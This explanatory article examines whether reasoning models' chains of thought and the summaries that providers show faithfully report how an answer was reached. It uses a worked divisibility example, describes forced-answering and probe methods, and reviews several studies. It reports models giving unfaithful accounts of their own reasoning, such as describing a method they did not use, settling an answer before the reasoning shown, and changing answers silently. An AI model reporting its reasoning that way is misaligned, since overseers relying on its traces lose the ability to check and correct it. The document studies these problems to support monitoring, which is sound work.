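# Whether a model's stated reasoning reports a finished conclusion or an unrevised one

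## What finished, checked and revised conclusions look like in a model's reasoning

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before it answers a question. This working can run from a few lines to hundreds of steps, and it often looks like a person's rough notes, with a first attempt, a doubt, a correction and a check. Developers and users read it to find mistakes and to decide how much to rely on an answer. Some also pass it to a monitor, which is a second model or a person that judges the first model's reasoning or actions.

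Much published work assumes that the trace gives a true account of the model's computation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025. The method or the safety argument depended on this assumption in 21.7 per cent of all the papers and in 40 per cent of the 35 medical papers.

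Stated reasoning is any text in which a model presents how it reached an answer. Its forms are the trace, the explanation inside an answer, and the reasoning summary. The summary is a shorter account, usually written by another model, that a provider shows in place of the trace. In all three forms, a conclusion can look equally finished whether the model tested it, corrected it or started from it.

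### How a model produces a trace and then an answer

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, then adds one. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes two phases. Given a question q, the model first draws a trace c from P(c | q), generating it between markers that open and close the thinking. It then draws the answer a from P(a | q, c).

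In the second expression, the trace can shape the answer, because the model has c as input when it writes a. But the model also has the question as input, and P(a | q, c) may hardly change when c does. In that case the model would have given the same answer after a quite different trace, even if the actual trace reads like a good derivation.

Training does not necessarily make a model's stated reasoning match its computation. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on an open-weight reasoning model, describes training a version called R1-Zero with two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for placing the reasoning between designated markers. The developers left out neural reward models, which could have scored individual steps, because they had seen models learn to exploit them. This scheme favours traces that help produce right answers, but it gives no extra reward for describing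 the computation accurately. Other developers may train differently, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also warns that there is no specific reason why a trace must match the true process.

A further difficulty is that a model's components work in parallel, while its written reasoning is a single sequence. Barez and colleagues suggest that, to solve 24 ÷ 3, a model might simultaneously retrieve a memorised fact, use the multiplication table for 8 and compute the division, then write out only one procedure. When several routes lead to the same result, one can take over if another fails, so deleting a written step often doesn't change the answer. They acknowledge that most of the evidence for this account comes from smaller models.

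### A constructed example

The trace below is an invented example, not model output, that briefly shows the different events. The question is how many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 3 but not both.

1. There are 50 multiples of 2 and 33 multiples of 3.
2. Multiples of both are multiples of 6, and there are 16 of those.
3. So the count is 50 + 33 - 16 = 67.
4. Wait: the question says "not both", and 67 still includes the multiples of 6.
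5. They have to come out of both groups, so the count is 50 + 33 - 32 = 51.
6. Check: 34 numbers are divisible by 2 only and 17 by 3 only, and 34 + 17 = 51.
7. Check again: every block of six numbers contains three that qualify. Sixteen blocks give 48, and 98, 99 and 100 bring the total to 51.

The final answer is 51. Both 67 and 51 are candidate answers, which are answers the model states or favours at some point, whether or not it keeps them. Step 5 contains a revision, in which the model replaces one candidate with another. Steps 6 and 7 are confirmatory checks because they leave the candidate unchanged.

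Commitment is the point after which the model's favoured answer no longer changes. The favoured answer is the one the model would be most likely to give if it had to answer at that moment. In the written reasoning, commitment comes at step 5, but the text alone can't establish which answer the model favoured at each step. If the model had to answer after step 3, it might give 67, or it might give 51, in which case the doubt at step 4 would be only a matter of wording.

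### Four ways to arrive at the same answer

Suppose first that the model would have answered 51 before writing anything, and that its trace only sets out a calculation ending in 51. The answer was settled before the text began, and nothing tested it. If the text still reads as deliberation, researchers call this performative reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found signs of it in two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. On questions that mainly called for recall, they could read the final answer from the models' internal states well before the text revealed it.

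An answer settled early may well be right. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted small Qwen3 models from each step of their responses to mathematics problems and recorded the answers they reached. With its thinking mode on, the smallest model was more likely than not to end correctly from the first step onward in 61 per cent of responses, against 24 per cent with the mode off. Wrong answers were seldom settled this early. This happened in 12.4 per cent of incorrect responses with thinking on and in 1 to 3 per cent with it off. Because the restarted models could still reason further, these figures show only that a model would probably reach the answer, not that it could give it at once.

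A model might instead reach 51 at the first attempt, run the two checks in steps 6 and 7, and keep its answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined traces from eight models on five sets of mathematics problems, and classed over 90 per cent of the passages between one candidate answer and the next as confirmatory. Some of those passages may still have been useful checks, because a sound check of a right answer also leaves it unchanged. The count in step 6, for example, is a real test of the arithmetic, since it would have exposed the error if applied to 67. The absence of a revision doesn't show whether a model would act on such a result.

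The seven steps as printed show a candidate being revised. This is more than a change of wording only if the model's favoured answer changes too. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for such changes by cutting traces after each sentence and making the model answer. In a good proportion of traces from gpt-oss-20b, the model gave one or more other answers with high confidence before settling on its final one, so such revisions do occur. A trace can also combine cases, as in the example, where 67 is revised, then 51 is tested and kept.

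In the remaining case, the model revises an answer but the summary or final answer doesn't report the revision. A summary of the example could read: "I counted the multiples of 2 and of 3 and removed the multiples of 6 from each group, which gives 51." Every statement in it fits the trace, but it omits the earlier answer of 67. The model may also change its answer after the trace without saying so, as when the trace ends at 67 and the model answers 51.

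Phan and colleagues produced this second pattern by inserting arithmetic errors into traces. On grade-school problems, their DeepSeek-R1 models then gave the correct answer in 55 to 78 per cent of cases, even though the reasoning still ended in the wrong result. The pattern persisted on newly written problems, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation. It also persisted when the researchers hid the question, so the models were not just solving the problem afresh. But it appeared in less than 2 per cent of cases in ordinary traces.

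There is little other evidence on natural traces. Barez and colleagues cite *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) for silent corrections, but an appendix to that paper reports them only in cases where the model had probably seen the question in training. Silent corrections between trace and answer therefore seem uncommon in ordinary mathematics. Measuring how often summaries drop a revision would require both the trace and the summary. An unannounced change does not always correct a mistake. In an example from *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the model QwQ explicitly rejects a misleading step that the researchers had inserted, but its final choice still differs from its original one.

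### Faithfulness, correctness, completeness and legibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer. It is easy to confuse with three other qualities a reader may want.

A trace is correct if its steps and answer are right. If a model stops at step 3 and answers 67 because of that calculation, its trace is faithful but wrong. The instructions for judges in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for faithfulness, explicitly allow a trace with a false calculation to count as faithful. A model can also reach a right answer through wrong steps. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) gives a case in which a model added 7 to the wrong quantity but still got the right answer, because that quantity and the correct one were both 0. For this reason, *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) advises researchers to verify intermediate steps as well as results,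 for instance by checking the arithmetic or replaying an agent's tool calls.

The text is complete if it includes everything that mattered. The one-sentence summary above is incomplete but not false, because it describes a valid route to 51 and omits the abandoned candidate. Researchers disagree about how far omission counts against faithfulness, and much of the disagreement is about the hint test. This test adds a cue to a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and checks whether a model swayed by the cue mentions it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that any verbal account of a distributed computation must leave things out. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test passed another test of faithfulness.

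Barez and colleagues take the stricter view that reasoning must be complete to be faithful. They also require that changing a step can change the conclusion, that the conclusion depends on the reasoning, and, less firmly, that the reasoning is sound. In one of their examples, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and found that it combined something like a lookup table for approximate sums with features that calculate. When asked how it had reached the result, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues classify this description as incomplete. That label seems too mild, because the model left out the method it used and also described another, and the description would be merely incomplete only if the model had used both. An omission and an invented method warrant different conclusions, which is a good reason to keep completeness and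 faithfulness separate.

Legibility is whether a reader can follow the text. The scoring instructions in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) rate it separately from completeness, so a trace in a different language from the question can receive the lowest mark for legibility and full marks for completeness. The reverse problem, a legible trace that leaves out something important, is harder to spot. Du and colleagues compare two sentences from one trace on a geometry problem, both of which raise the possibility of a mistake. One suggests rechecking the problem setup, and it made no difference to the model's chance of reaching its final answer. The other questions the coordinates of a point, and it raised that chance from about 52 to about 94 per cent. Both sentences are in clear English, but a reader cannot tell from the wording which one mattered.

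### The order of the checks and the access they need

The first check is what kind of text one has, because a test on a summary may reveal more about the summariser than about the model. The second is where in the text the answer stops changing. One can judge only after these two checks whether later self-critique could still have changed the answer, whether the answer depends on the written steps, and whether the text omits some influence. The checks require different kinds of access.

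| Check | What the investigator does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the text | Establishes whether it is a trace, a summary or an explanation in the answer | Text only, with the provider's documentation |
| Find where the answer settles | Lists the candidate answers in order, then cuts the trace at successive points and makes the model answer at once (forced answering) | Text only for the list; control of the trace for the cuts |
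| Look for an answer not yet written | Trains a small classifier, an activation probe, to read the coming answer from the model | Internal states |
| Test self-critique | Compares many continuations from just before and just after the passage | Repeated sampling and control of the trace |
| Test dependence on the steps | Deletes steps or inserts errors and lets the model continue | Control of the trace |
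| Look for omitted influences | Adds a cue to the question and compares the answers and the reasoning (hint test) | Repeated sampling, with control of the question |

A careful reader can learn a good deal from the text of a trace alone. For example, they can notice when it gives the long side of a triangle as 16 and later uses 13 without explanation. But if the model took a shortcut and still wrote a coherent trace, the text has no such inconsistency, and Barez and colleagues conclude that only access to the model's internal states can detect the shortcut.

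Repeated sampling works without access to the model's internals, but it takes a lot of compute. Du and colleagues drew 50 continuations at every step, or 5,000 for a 100-step response.

An investigator who controls the trace can shorten or rewrite it and have the model continue from there. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) used both cuts and inserted mistakes. The method works because a restarted model cannot tell the altered text from its own, as Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) explains for general readers. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes three results of an inserted error: the model passes over it and answers correctly, corrects it in the text, or carries it through to a wrong answer. However, edits can create text that the model would hardly ever write, and a changed answer may then reflect the oddity of the text more than the importance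 of the step.

Internal states offer the closest view, but a model may not use the information found there. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo-3 on addition problems. Probes could read the carried digits from the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Dalton then tried to swap a carry for its opposite, which should have changed exactly one digit of the answer. On 64 pairs of problems, one method produced the predicted answer in 1.6 per cent of cases for an early version and 12.5 per cent for the final one, and a second method never produced it. The failure may lie in the methods, as Dalton notes. Even so, a probe that finds 51 at step 2 shows only that the answer is available by then, and the model may still go on to favour 67.

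## Establish whether the text is the reasoning, a summary of it, or the final answer

The text beside an answer usually reads like first-person working, so it is hard to tell from its appearance whether it is the model's reasoning or a summary of it. For example, a sample response in Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 in a few terse lines of arithmetic that look like a raw trace but are a summary.

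Whether the text is the reasoning, a summary of it, or the final answer depends on the provider, the model, the date and often a setting in the request. The best evidence is therefore the documentation that applied when the model produced the text.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show

In autumn 2026, none of the three companies returned the full trace through its API, the interface that other programs use to send requests to a model.

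As of 22 November 2026, OpenAI hides the raw reasoning tokens and provides a summary only when a developer requests one. The summary's level of detail varies by model. OpenAI's sample summary, for a question about the capital of France, gives the answer as Paris, calls this "a well-known fact", and then discusses how brief and how charming the reply should be. It shows what the model was going to answer but almost nothing about how the model reached that answer.

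As of 25 November 2026, Anthropic lets developers choose between a summary of the model's reasoning and an empty field. The empty field is the default on Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models. Either way, the response also includes the full reasoning trace in encrypted form, so that the model can use it later in the conversation, but the developer cannot read it.

As of 6 September 2026, Google gives developers only summaries of what it calls Gemini's "raw thoughts", and only if they turn the summaries on. It advises developers who get an unexpected response to read the summary to see how the model "arrived at its conclusion". This advice depends on the summary preserving the order of the raw thoughts and any doubts expressed in them, which developers can't check from the summary alone.

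Anthropic says that a different model writes its summaries and the model doing the thinking never receives them. OpenAI refers to "summarizers" that differ between its models, but its section on summaries doesn't name the model that writes them, and neither does Google's.

The companies give brief reasons for withholding the trace. Anthropic cites "preventing misuse", and it recommends the empty field for applications that don't display the thinking because the answer then starts to appear sooner. OpenAI cites safety in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, an undated guide that uses o3 and o4-mini as examples. OpenAI's November guide also mentions distillation, which means training one model on the output of another, but only to explain why the API removes stored reasoning when a developer switches, for instance, to another model family in mid-conversation.

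These policies have changed over time, so an old transcript may contain a different kind of text from a new one. In June 2025, according to Anthropic's *extended thinking*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models returned summaries. The system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 says that about 5 per cent of thought processes were long enough to need summarising and that the rest were shown in full. In *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, a forum discussion, one participant quotes this passage and another notes that the cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 no longer contain it. The participants disagreed about what Opus 4.6 displayed. One doubted that a summariser was involved because the text appeared in real time, but Anthropic's summaries also appear as the model works.

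The detail in a reasoning summary can also depend on the product. In July 2026 a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, sent GPT-5.6 Luna the same puzzle about 12 coins through Codex and through the paid API, and asked for a detailed summary each time. The user reports in *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries* that the API returned whole paragraphs, while Codex returned five headings, such as "Polishing complete 12-coin weighing strategy with proofs". This was one run on each route, so it shows only that such a difference can occur. The five headings contain no answer, so a reader can't tell from them whether the model revised one.

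### Telling the texts apart

Readers can test whether a text is the full reasoning trace by comparing its length with the number of reasoning tokens. All three companies charge for the full trace even when they show only part of it, and OpenAI and Google report the count with each response. In the coin puzzle, the API reported 2,588 reasoning tokens, so a few short paragraphs could not have been the whole trace. A close match would be weaker evidence that the text is the full trace, since a rewritten text can be as long as the original.

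A model may have reasoned even if its reasoning field is empty. On Anthropic's API, a thinking block with no text usually means that a setting has hidden the summary. When the model skips thinking on a simple request, the response has no thinking block. In *Gemini の思考*, the Japanese version of its guide, Google tells developers to allow for thought blocks with an empty or missing summary. Images, for example, may have no text summary.

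Sometimes a developer requests a summary and doesn't receive one. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a user reported in July 2025 that more than 90 per cent of o3's responses lacked the detailed summary requested. JD42 reported a similar failure with the "concise" setting in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*. These are complaints from individual users, not measurements across many accounts.

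Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) give more systematic figures in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* They asked GPT-5.4 to forecast how the European Court of Human Rights would rule in freedom of expression cases, using three prompts. One described only the task, one added an expert's steps for reasoning about such cases, and one used steps that the model had derived from the Court's guide.

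| Prompt | Mean reasoning tokens billed | Mean tokens in the answer | Cases with an empty summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 1,709 | 1,341 | 50% |
| Expert's steps | 2,016 | 963 | 20% |
| Steps derived from the guide | 3,550 | 1,230 | 7% |

If the percentages refer to all 30 cases in the dataset, they amount to 15, 6 and 2 empty summaries. Summaries were missing most often where the model reasoned least, but even there OpenAI billed an average of well over a thousand reasoning tokens per case. The cause of the difference is unclear because the prompt based on the guide also ran with a higher reasoning-effort setting. Raina and colleagues treat the missing summaries as a limit on what the provider discloses, not as a sign that the model reasoned little.

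They also graded the argument in the final answer rather than the summaries that did arrive, which they regarded as "possibly unfaithful". This is a sensible choice for judging the argument, but the result is weak evidence of how the model decided. Law students rated the answers as more comprehensive when the prompt included the expert's steps, at 4.45 out of 5 against 3.95 when it described only the task. The steps did not improve the forecasts. Accuracy was 77 per cent with them and 82 per cent without, a difference of one case, and always predicting a violation would also have scored 77 per cent.

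The final answer is the easiest text to identify because the API returns it separately from any thinking. It is written for the user and can omit things in the thinking, including a cue that influenced the model.

An explanation that the user requests afterwards is even further from the original reasoning. By default, OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 do not receive the reasoning from earlier turns, and Anthropic's API removes it for many older Claude models. When a user asks such a model how it reached its last answer, it can only reconstruct an explanation from the visible conversation. Newer models receive their earlier reasoning by default but can still describe it inaccurately. Several recent Claude models may also refuse to set out their internal reasoning in the answer.

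Agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as file editors, can also write progress updates that a reader may mistake for reasoning. Some recent Claude models write these updates between tool calls to tell the user what they have found and what they will do next. If a developer asks for summaries, Anthropic returns the updates in the same kind of block as the reasoning, so the developer can't tell them apart. A block that reads "Confirmed the cause" may therefore be a report to the user, with the evidence elsewhere in the trace. Anthropic has a setting, still in beta in November 2026, that returns only the text of the updates.

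### How a summary changes the status of a claim

Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) report in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that the hidden reasoning of commercial models is more detailed than the summaries shown to users. The omitted detail matters most when it shows how confident the model was in a claim.

A claim in a trace is a candidate if the model proposes it and leaves it open, doubted if the model questions it without resolving the doubt, withdrawn if the model rejects or replaces it, and final if the model still relies on it at the end. A "candidate answer", in the sense used so far, can have any of these four statuses. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the thinking, but a summary can keep an idea while changing its status.

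The divisibility trace, in which 51 replaces 67, shows how. Here are three invented summaries of it:

- Faithful: "There are 50 multiples of 2, 33 of 3 and 16 of 6. Subtracting 16 once gave 67, but that still included the multiples of 6. Subtracting them from both groups gave 51. Counts by group and by blocks of six confirmed it."
- Without the revision: "There are 50 multiples of 2, 33 of 3 and 16 of 6. Subtracting the multiples of 6 from both groups gave 51. Counts by group and by blocks of six confirmed it."
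- Reporting 67: "There are 50 multiples of 2, 33 of 3 and 16 of 6. Adding the first two numbers and subtracting the third gave 67."

The summary that omits the revision contains nothing false, but a reader would conclude that the model found 51 on its first attempt and then checked it. They would have no reason to look for the mistake about "not both". Someone who wanted to know whether this model catches its own errors would draw the wrong conclusion, because the model did catch one here.

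The summary that gives 67 presents a withdrawn claim as the result. If the final answer were 51, it would look as if the model had silently changed its answer after the trace. Such changes seem to be uncommon in ordinary mathematics, so a reader who finds this mismatch should consider an error in the summary before drawing conclusions about the model.

A summariser could produce this error by writing too soon. Google offers rolling summaries that appear while the model is still working, and Anthropic's can also appear in instalments. An instalment written right after step 3 can't include the correction in steps 4 and 5. A later instalment may include it, but someone who reads only the first will take 67 for the answer. On Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, the opening lines of the displayed thinking are also more detailed than the rest, which could give an early candidate more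 space than its correction.

A summary can make a guess look like a finding by leaving out "I think". If step 2 had read "there are 16 of those, I think", all three summaries would present the 16 as established. The number is right, but the reader couldn't tell which part of the calculation the model was unsure about.

If the summary keeps only the end of the trace, it might read: "Each block of six contains three numbers that qualify, which gives 48, and 98, 99 and 100 bring the total to 51." This is step 7, where the model checked its answer, but it now looks like how the model found it.

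A summary can also change the order of claims. OpenAI's sample about Paris states the answer in its first sentence. If a summary of the divisibility trace began "51 numbers qualify", it would suggest that the model started from its answer, although 51 first appears in step 5. Anyone who wants to know when the model settled on an answer therefore needs the trace itself.

### Testing a summariser on an open-weight model

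An investigator can count these changes using an open-weight model, since its published parameters let anyone run it and keep the full output. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks services that host gpt-oss to return the raw trace in a separate field unless the request excludes it. OpenAI does not offer the raw trace for the models it hosts itself. The test has five steps.

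1. Collect traces from the model, and make sure that many of them contain a revision. A random sample of mathematics traces would consist mostly of confirmatory checks and would reveal little about how the summariser handles withdrawn claims.
2. List the claims in each trace in order, and label each one candidate, doubted, withdrawn or final according to its last status. In the divisibility trace, 67 is proposed, then doubted, then replaced, so its label is withdrawn.
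3. Give the summariser the trace and ask for a summary of a fixed length. Leave out the final answer at first, then repeat the test with the answer included, because a summariser that knows the answer may tidy the trace to fit it.
4. Have a second person, who has not seen the labels, mark the status of each listed claim in the summary, or mark it as missing.
5. Count the claims that keep their status. Then take every pair of claims that appears in both texts, and count the pairs that keep their order.

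For the three invented summaries, the result would be as follows.

| Claim | Trace | Faithful | Without the revision | Reporting 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 multiples of 2 and 33 of 3 | Final | Final | Final | Final |
| 16 multiples of 6 | Final | Final | Final | Final |
| The count is 67 | Withdrawn | Withdrawn | Missing | Final |
| The count is 51 | Final | Final | Final | Missing |
| The count by group gives 51 | Final | Final | Final | Missing |
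| The count by blocks gives 51 | Final | Final | Final | Missing |
| Claims that keep their status | | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

The summary without the revision scores 5 of 6 (83 per cent) for status, even though it omits the only withdrawn claim in the trace. It scores 10 of 10 for order, because the five remaining claims form ten pairs and all ten match the trace. If the summary opened with the answer, 51, two of those pairs would be reversed, because the answer would come before both sets of multiples. The order score would then fall to 8 of 10, and the status score would not change.

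An overall score can hide the same problem in a larger sample. Suppose an investigator labels 40 claims from ten traces and gets these results, which are also invented.

| Status in the trace | Claims | Status kept | Changed to final | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Doubted | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Withdrawn | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Final | 24 | 23 | – | 1 |
| All | 40 | 28 | 5 | 7 |

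The summariser scores 28 out of 40 overall (70 per cent), with 96 per cent on final claims and 5 out of 16 (31 per cent) on all the others. It would be good enough for finding out what the model concluded, but a bad choice for finding out what it considered and rejected. When the summary omits a claim, the reader has less information, but when it presents a doubted or withdrawn claim as final, the reader comes away with a false belief about the trace.

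Six withdrawn claims are too few for a firm estimate. Two of the six were kept, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate of about 10 to 70 per cent. If 33 of 100 were kept, the interval would be about 25 to 43 per cent. Even that would be somewhat too narrow if several of the claims came from the same trace, because the calculation treats them as independent.

The labels are another source of error. Two people may divide a trace into claims differently, or disagree about whether "hmm, let me see" expresses a doubt, so they should label some of the traces separately and compare the results. A language model could label many more, but Raina and colleagues found that their three grader models were consistent yet agreed only weakly with their trained law students. Researchers would need to check any automatic labels against human labels for the same traces.

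Even a perfect score shows only that the summary matches the text of the trace, not that the model's preferred answer changed at the same point as the answer in the text.

The score also applies only to the summariser, prompt and length the investigator tested. Outsiders can't apply it to the summaries that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google display, because they don't have those summarisers to run on traces they can read. Anthropic also warned in 2025 that its summarising could change, so a result might not hold a year later. The providers have both the full reasoning and the summaries, so they could run this test themselves.

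## Find the point in the text where the answer settles

Listing the candidate answers in a trace, such as 67 and then 51 in the divisibility example, may put the settling point too late, because a model can favour an answer for some time before writing it down. *Concise-9B* (2026), which describes a model trained to think more briefly, compares statements such as "the answer is ..." with the answers the model gives when interrupted. The interrupted answers matched the final answer 65 to 86 per cent of the time before the statements settled on it, and 93 to 100 per cent of the time afterwards.

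This kind of interruption is forced answering, which, unlike an activation probe, needs no access to the model's internal states.

### How to force an answer

1. Generate a complete trace and record the final answer.
2. Split the trace into steps, for example sentences.
3. Give the model the question and the trace up to the end of step 1. Close the thinking and add a phrase that calls for an answer at once. Repeat this for every later step, and once with no reasoning at all.
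4. Record each answer and the probability the model gives it.
5. Mark which answers match the final one. Different forms of the same value, such as 3/2 and 1.5, count as a match.

A trace of n steps therefore needs n + 1 short answers. Each interruption happens on a copy, so the original trace doesn't change.

The phrase in step 3 can influence the model's answer. Scalena and colleagues use "Therefore, the final answer is", followed by the opening of a box for the answer. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, use "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem", which also implies that the model has finished. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, tested the effect of such a phrase on interrupted traces that also produced an answer without it. In 85.7 per cent of these cases, the answers with and without the phrase were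 both right or both wrong. That is good agreement, but an investigator should still try a second phrase before relying on the exact position of a change.

The number of cuts also affects the results. When Zhou and colleagues cut 240 traces every 512 tokens, they found 5 in which the model had a right answer early but ended with a wrong one. They found 7 when they cut the same traces every 256 tokens.

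Most studies record one answer per cut, usually the most probable one. This can miss changes in the probabilities. For example, the probability of 51 could fall from 0.95 to 0.55 without another answer overtaking it. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, instead forced 100 answers at each sentence and compared the full distribution of answers before and after that sentence. This captures more of the changes but requires a hundred times as many answers.

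### A boundary based on confidence

Scalena and colleagues turn the forced answers into a single settling point, which they call the commitment boundary. They start from the step confidence p_i, the highest probability the model gives to any answer after the first i sentences:

p_i = max P(answer | question, first i sentences, answer phrase)

The paper prints "arg max" here, which would return an answer instead of a probability, but the accompanying text describes a number. In practice, it is the probability of the answer's first token. The confidence with no reasoning is p_0 and the confidence after the whole trace is p_n. The threshold tau lies halfway between them:

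tau = p_0 + (p_n - p_0)/2

Each step then falls into one of three stages:

- No-guess: p_i is at or below tau.
- Mid-guess: p_i is above tau, but the forced answer differs from the model's final answer.
- Final-guess: p_i is above tau and the forced answer matches the final answer.

The commitment boundary is the step with the largest rise in confidence, p_i - p_(i-1). The stages are defined by comparing each forced answer with the model's own final answer rather than the correct one, so a model can settle on a wrong answer.

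An appendix to the paper defines p_i differently, as the probability of the first token of the final answer. The two definitions give the same value when the model favours its final answer. When the model is confident in some other answer, the main definition gives a high value and the appendix definition gives a low one. The mid-guess stage requires the main definition, because in that stage the model has high confidence in an answer it later drops.

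### The divisibility trace, step by step

Suppose forced answering on the divisibility trace gave the invented results below. Then tau is 0.10 + (0.95 - 0.10)/2 = 0.525.

| Cut after | Forced answer | Confidence | Change | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 33 | 0.10 | – | No-guess |
| Step 1 | 83 | 0.15 | +0.05 | No-guess |
| Step 2 | 67 | 0.20 | +0.05 | No-guess |
| Step 3 | 67 | 0.70 | +0.50 | Mid-guess |
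| Step 4 | 67 | 0.30 | -0.40 | No-guess |
| Step 5 | 51 | 0.90 | +0.60 | Final-guess |
| Step 6 | 51 | 0.93 | +0.03 | Final-guess |
| Step 7 | 51 | 0.95 | +0.02 | Final-guess |

The largest rise is at step 5, so the boundary falls where the text replaces 67 with 51. The model's confidence in 67 drops at step 4. It would have stayed near 0.70 if the "Wait" had been only a turn of phrase.

If the confidence at step 3 were 0.85 instead of 0.70 and everything else stayed the same, tau would still be 0.525, because it depends only on the first and last values. But the rise at step 3 would be 0.65, larger than the 0.60 at step 5, so the formula would put the boundary at step 3. That would mark the model as committed to 67, an answer it replaced two steps later.

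The error arises because the main definition measures confidence in any answer, and the appendix's definition would avoid it. At step 3, 67 has a probability of 0.85, so 51 can have at most 0.15. At step 4, 51 can have at most 0.30, so the largest rise in its probability must come at step 5. An investigator can also keep the main definition and look for the first step from which every forced answer matches the final one with confidence above tau. That gives step 5 in both versions of the series. Both methods require comparing the answers as well as the confidences.

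### Where three models settled

Scalena and colleagues applied the method to the open-weight models gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B. The questions came from MATH-500 and AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice graduate-level science).

Confidence usually rose in one large jump rather than gradually. In 3,119 gpt-oss-20b traces, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The jump came much earlier in Gemma-4 than in gpt-oss-20b. Gemma-4 often reached its boundary after 13 to 23 per cent of the tokens in the trace, depending on the dataset, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 per cent. After the boundary, confidence stayed above tau in every trace. Almost all the forced answers after the boundary also matched the final one, so the models rarely switched to another answer while staying confident.

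The gemma-4 result on AIME 2025 is based on few traces. Because p_i uses only the first token of an answer, it can't distinguish two answers that start with the same token, such as 49 and 420, which can both start with the token "4". The researchers discarded traces in which this happened, which removed about 9 per cent of traces overall but 51 of the 90 from gemma-4 on AIME 2025.

The mid-guesses look like real alternatives. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b traces with a mid-guess averaged 688 tokens, versus 306 for traces that went straight to the final answer. Separate traces of the same problem also tended to pass through the same wrong candidates, with a median overlap of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sentences that open with "wait" or "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it, so a reader can't find the boundary by looking for signs of doubt.

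The boundary sentence may only complete what an earlier sentence started, so it isn't necessarily the one that decided the answer. In the divisibility trace, step 5 produces the jump to 51, but the doubt at step 4 led the model to recalculate. Bogdan and colleagues found this kind of difference in 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter model. Calculations changed the forced answers most, but when the researchers replaced a sentence and let the model reason to the end, sentences in which the model made a plan or turned back from an earlier idea had more effect.

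### Traces the percentages leave out

Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which reasoning clearly helped, dropping any where the model answered correctly without reasoning or where the full trace raised the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.5. This makes sense for studying how reasoning produces an answer, and they acknowledge that it biases the sample. But it removes the cases where the model already had the right answer, which are the clearest examples of an answer settled before the text began. Including them would move the average settling point earlier.

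The filter as written should also remove nearly all traces that end in a wrong answer, because a model that prefers a wrong answer can't give the right one much more than half of the probability. Some apparently remained in a later experiment, where full traces on MATH-500 were right 80 per cent of the time. Still, the boundary figures mainly describe successful reasoning. They provide little evidence about when a model settles on a mistake, the case where a later check would be most useful.

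In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used no such filter and forced an answer after every sentence. Their models included gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-14B, and their tasks included writing a search query and choosing a tool. In the table, "never changed" means every forced answer, including the one with no reasoning, was the same.

| Task | gpt-oss-20b: never changed | gpt-oss-20b: tokens after last change | Qwen3-14B: never changed | Qwen3-14B: tokens after last change |
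|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 50.3% | 35.7% | 55.4% | 35.4% |
| Numeric answer | 8.0% | 25.4% | 18.2% | 50.5% |
| Search query | 88.4% | 15.5% | 68.5% | 54.4% |
| Tool selection | 93.0% | 49.6% | 96.4% | 44.6% |

The gpt-oss-20b figures are for medium reasoning effort, which Scalena and colleagues also used. The token shares seem to cover only traces with at least one change. Otherwise the share for tool selection would be above 90 per cent, since almost all tool-selection traces are entirely "after" the answer.

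When the answer settles depends heavily on the task. On numeric problems, gpt-oss-20b rarely kept the answer it would have given without reasoning, and its last change came about three-quarters of the way through the trace. On multiple-choice questions, it kept its first answer half the time, partly because there were only four options to choose from.

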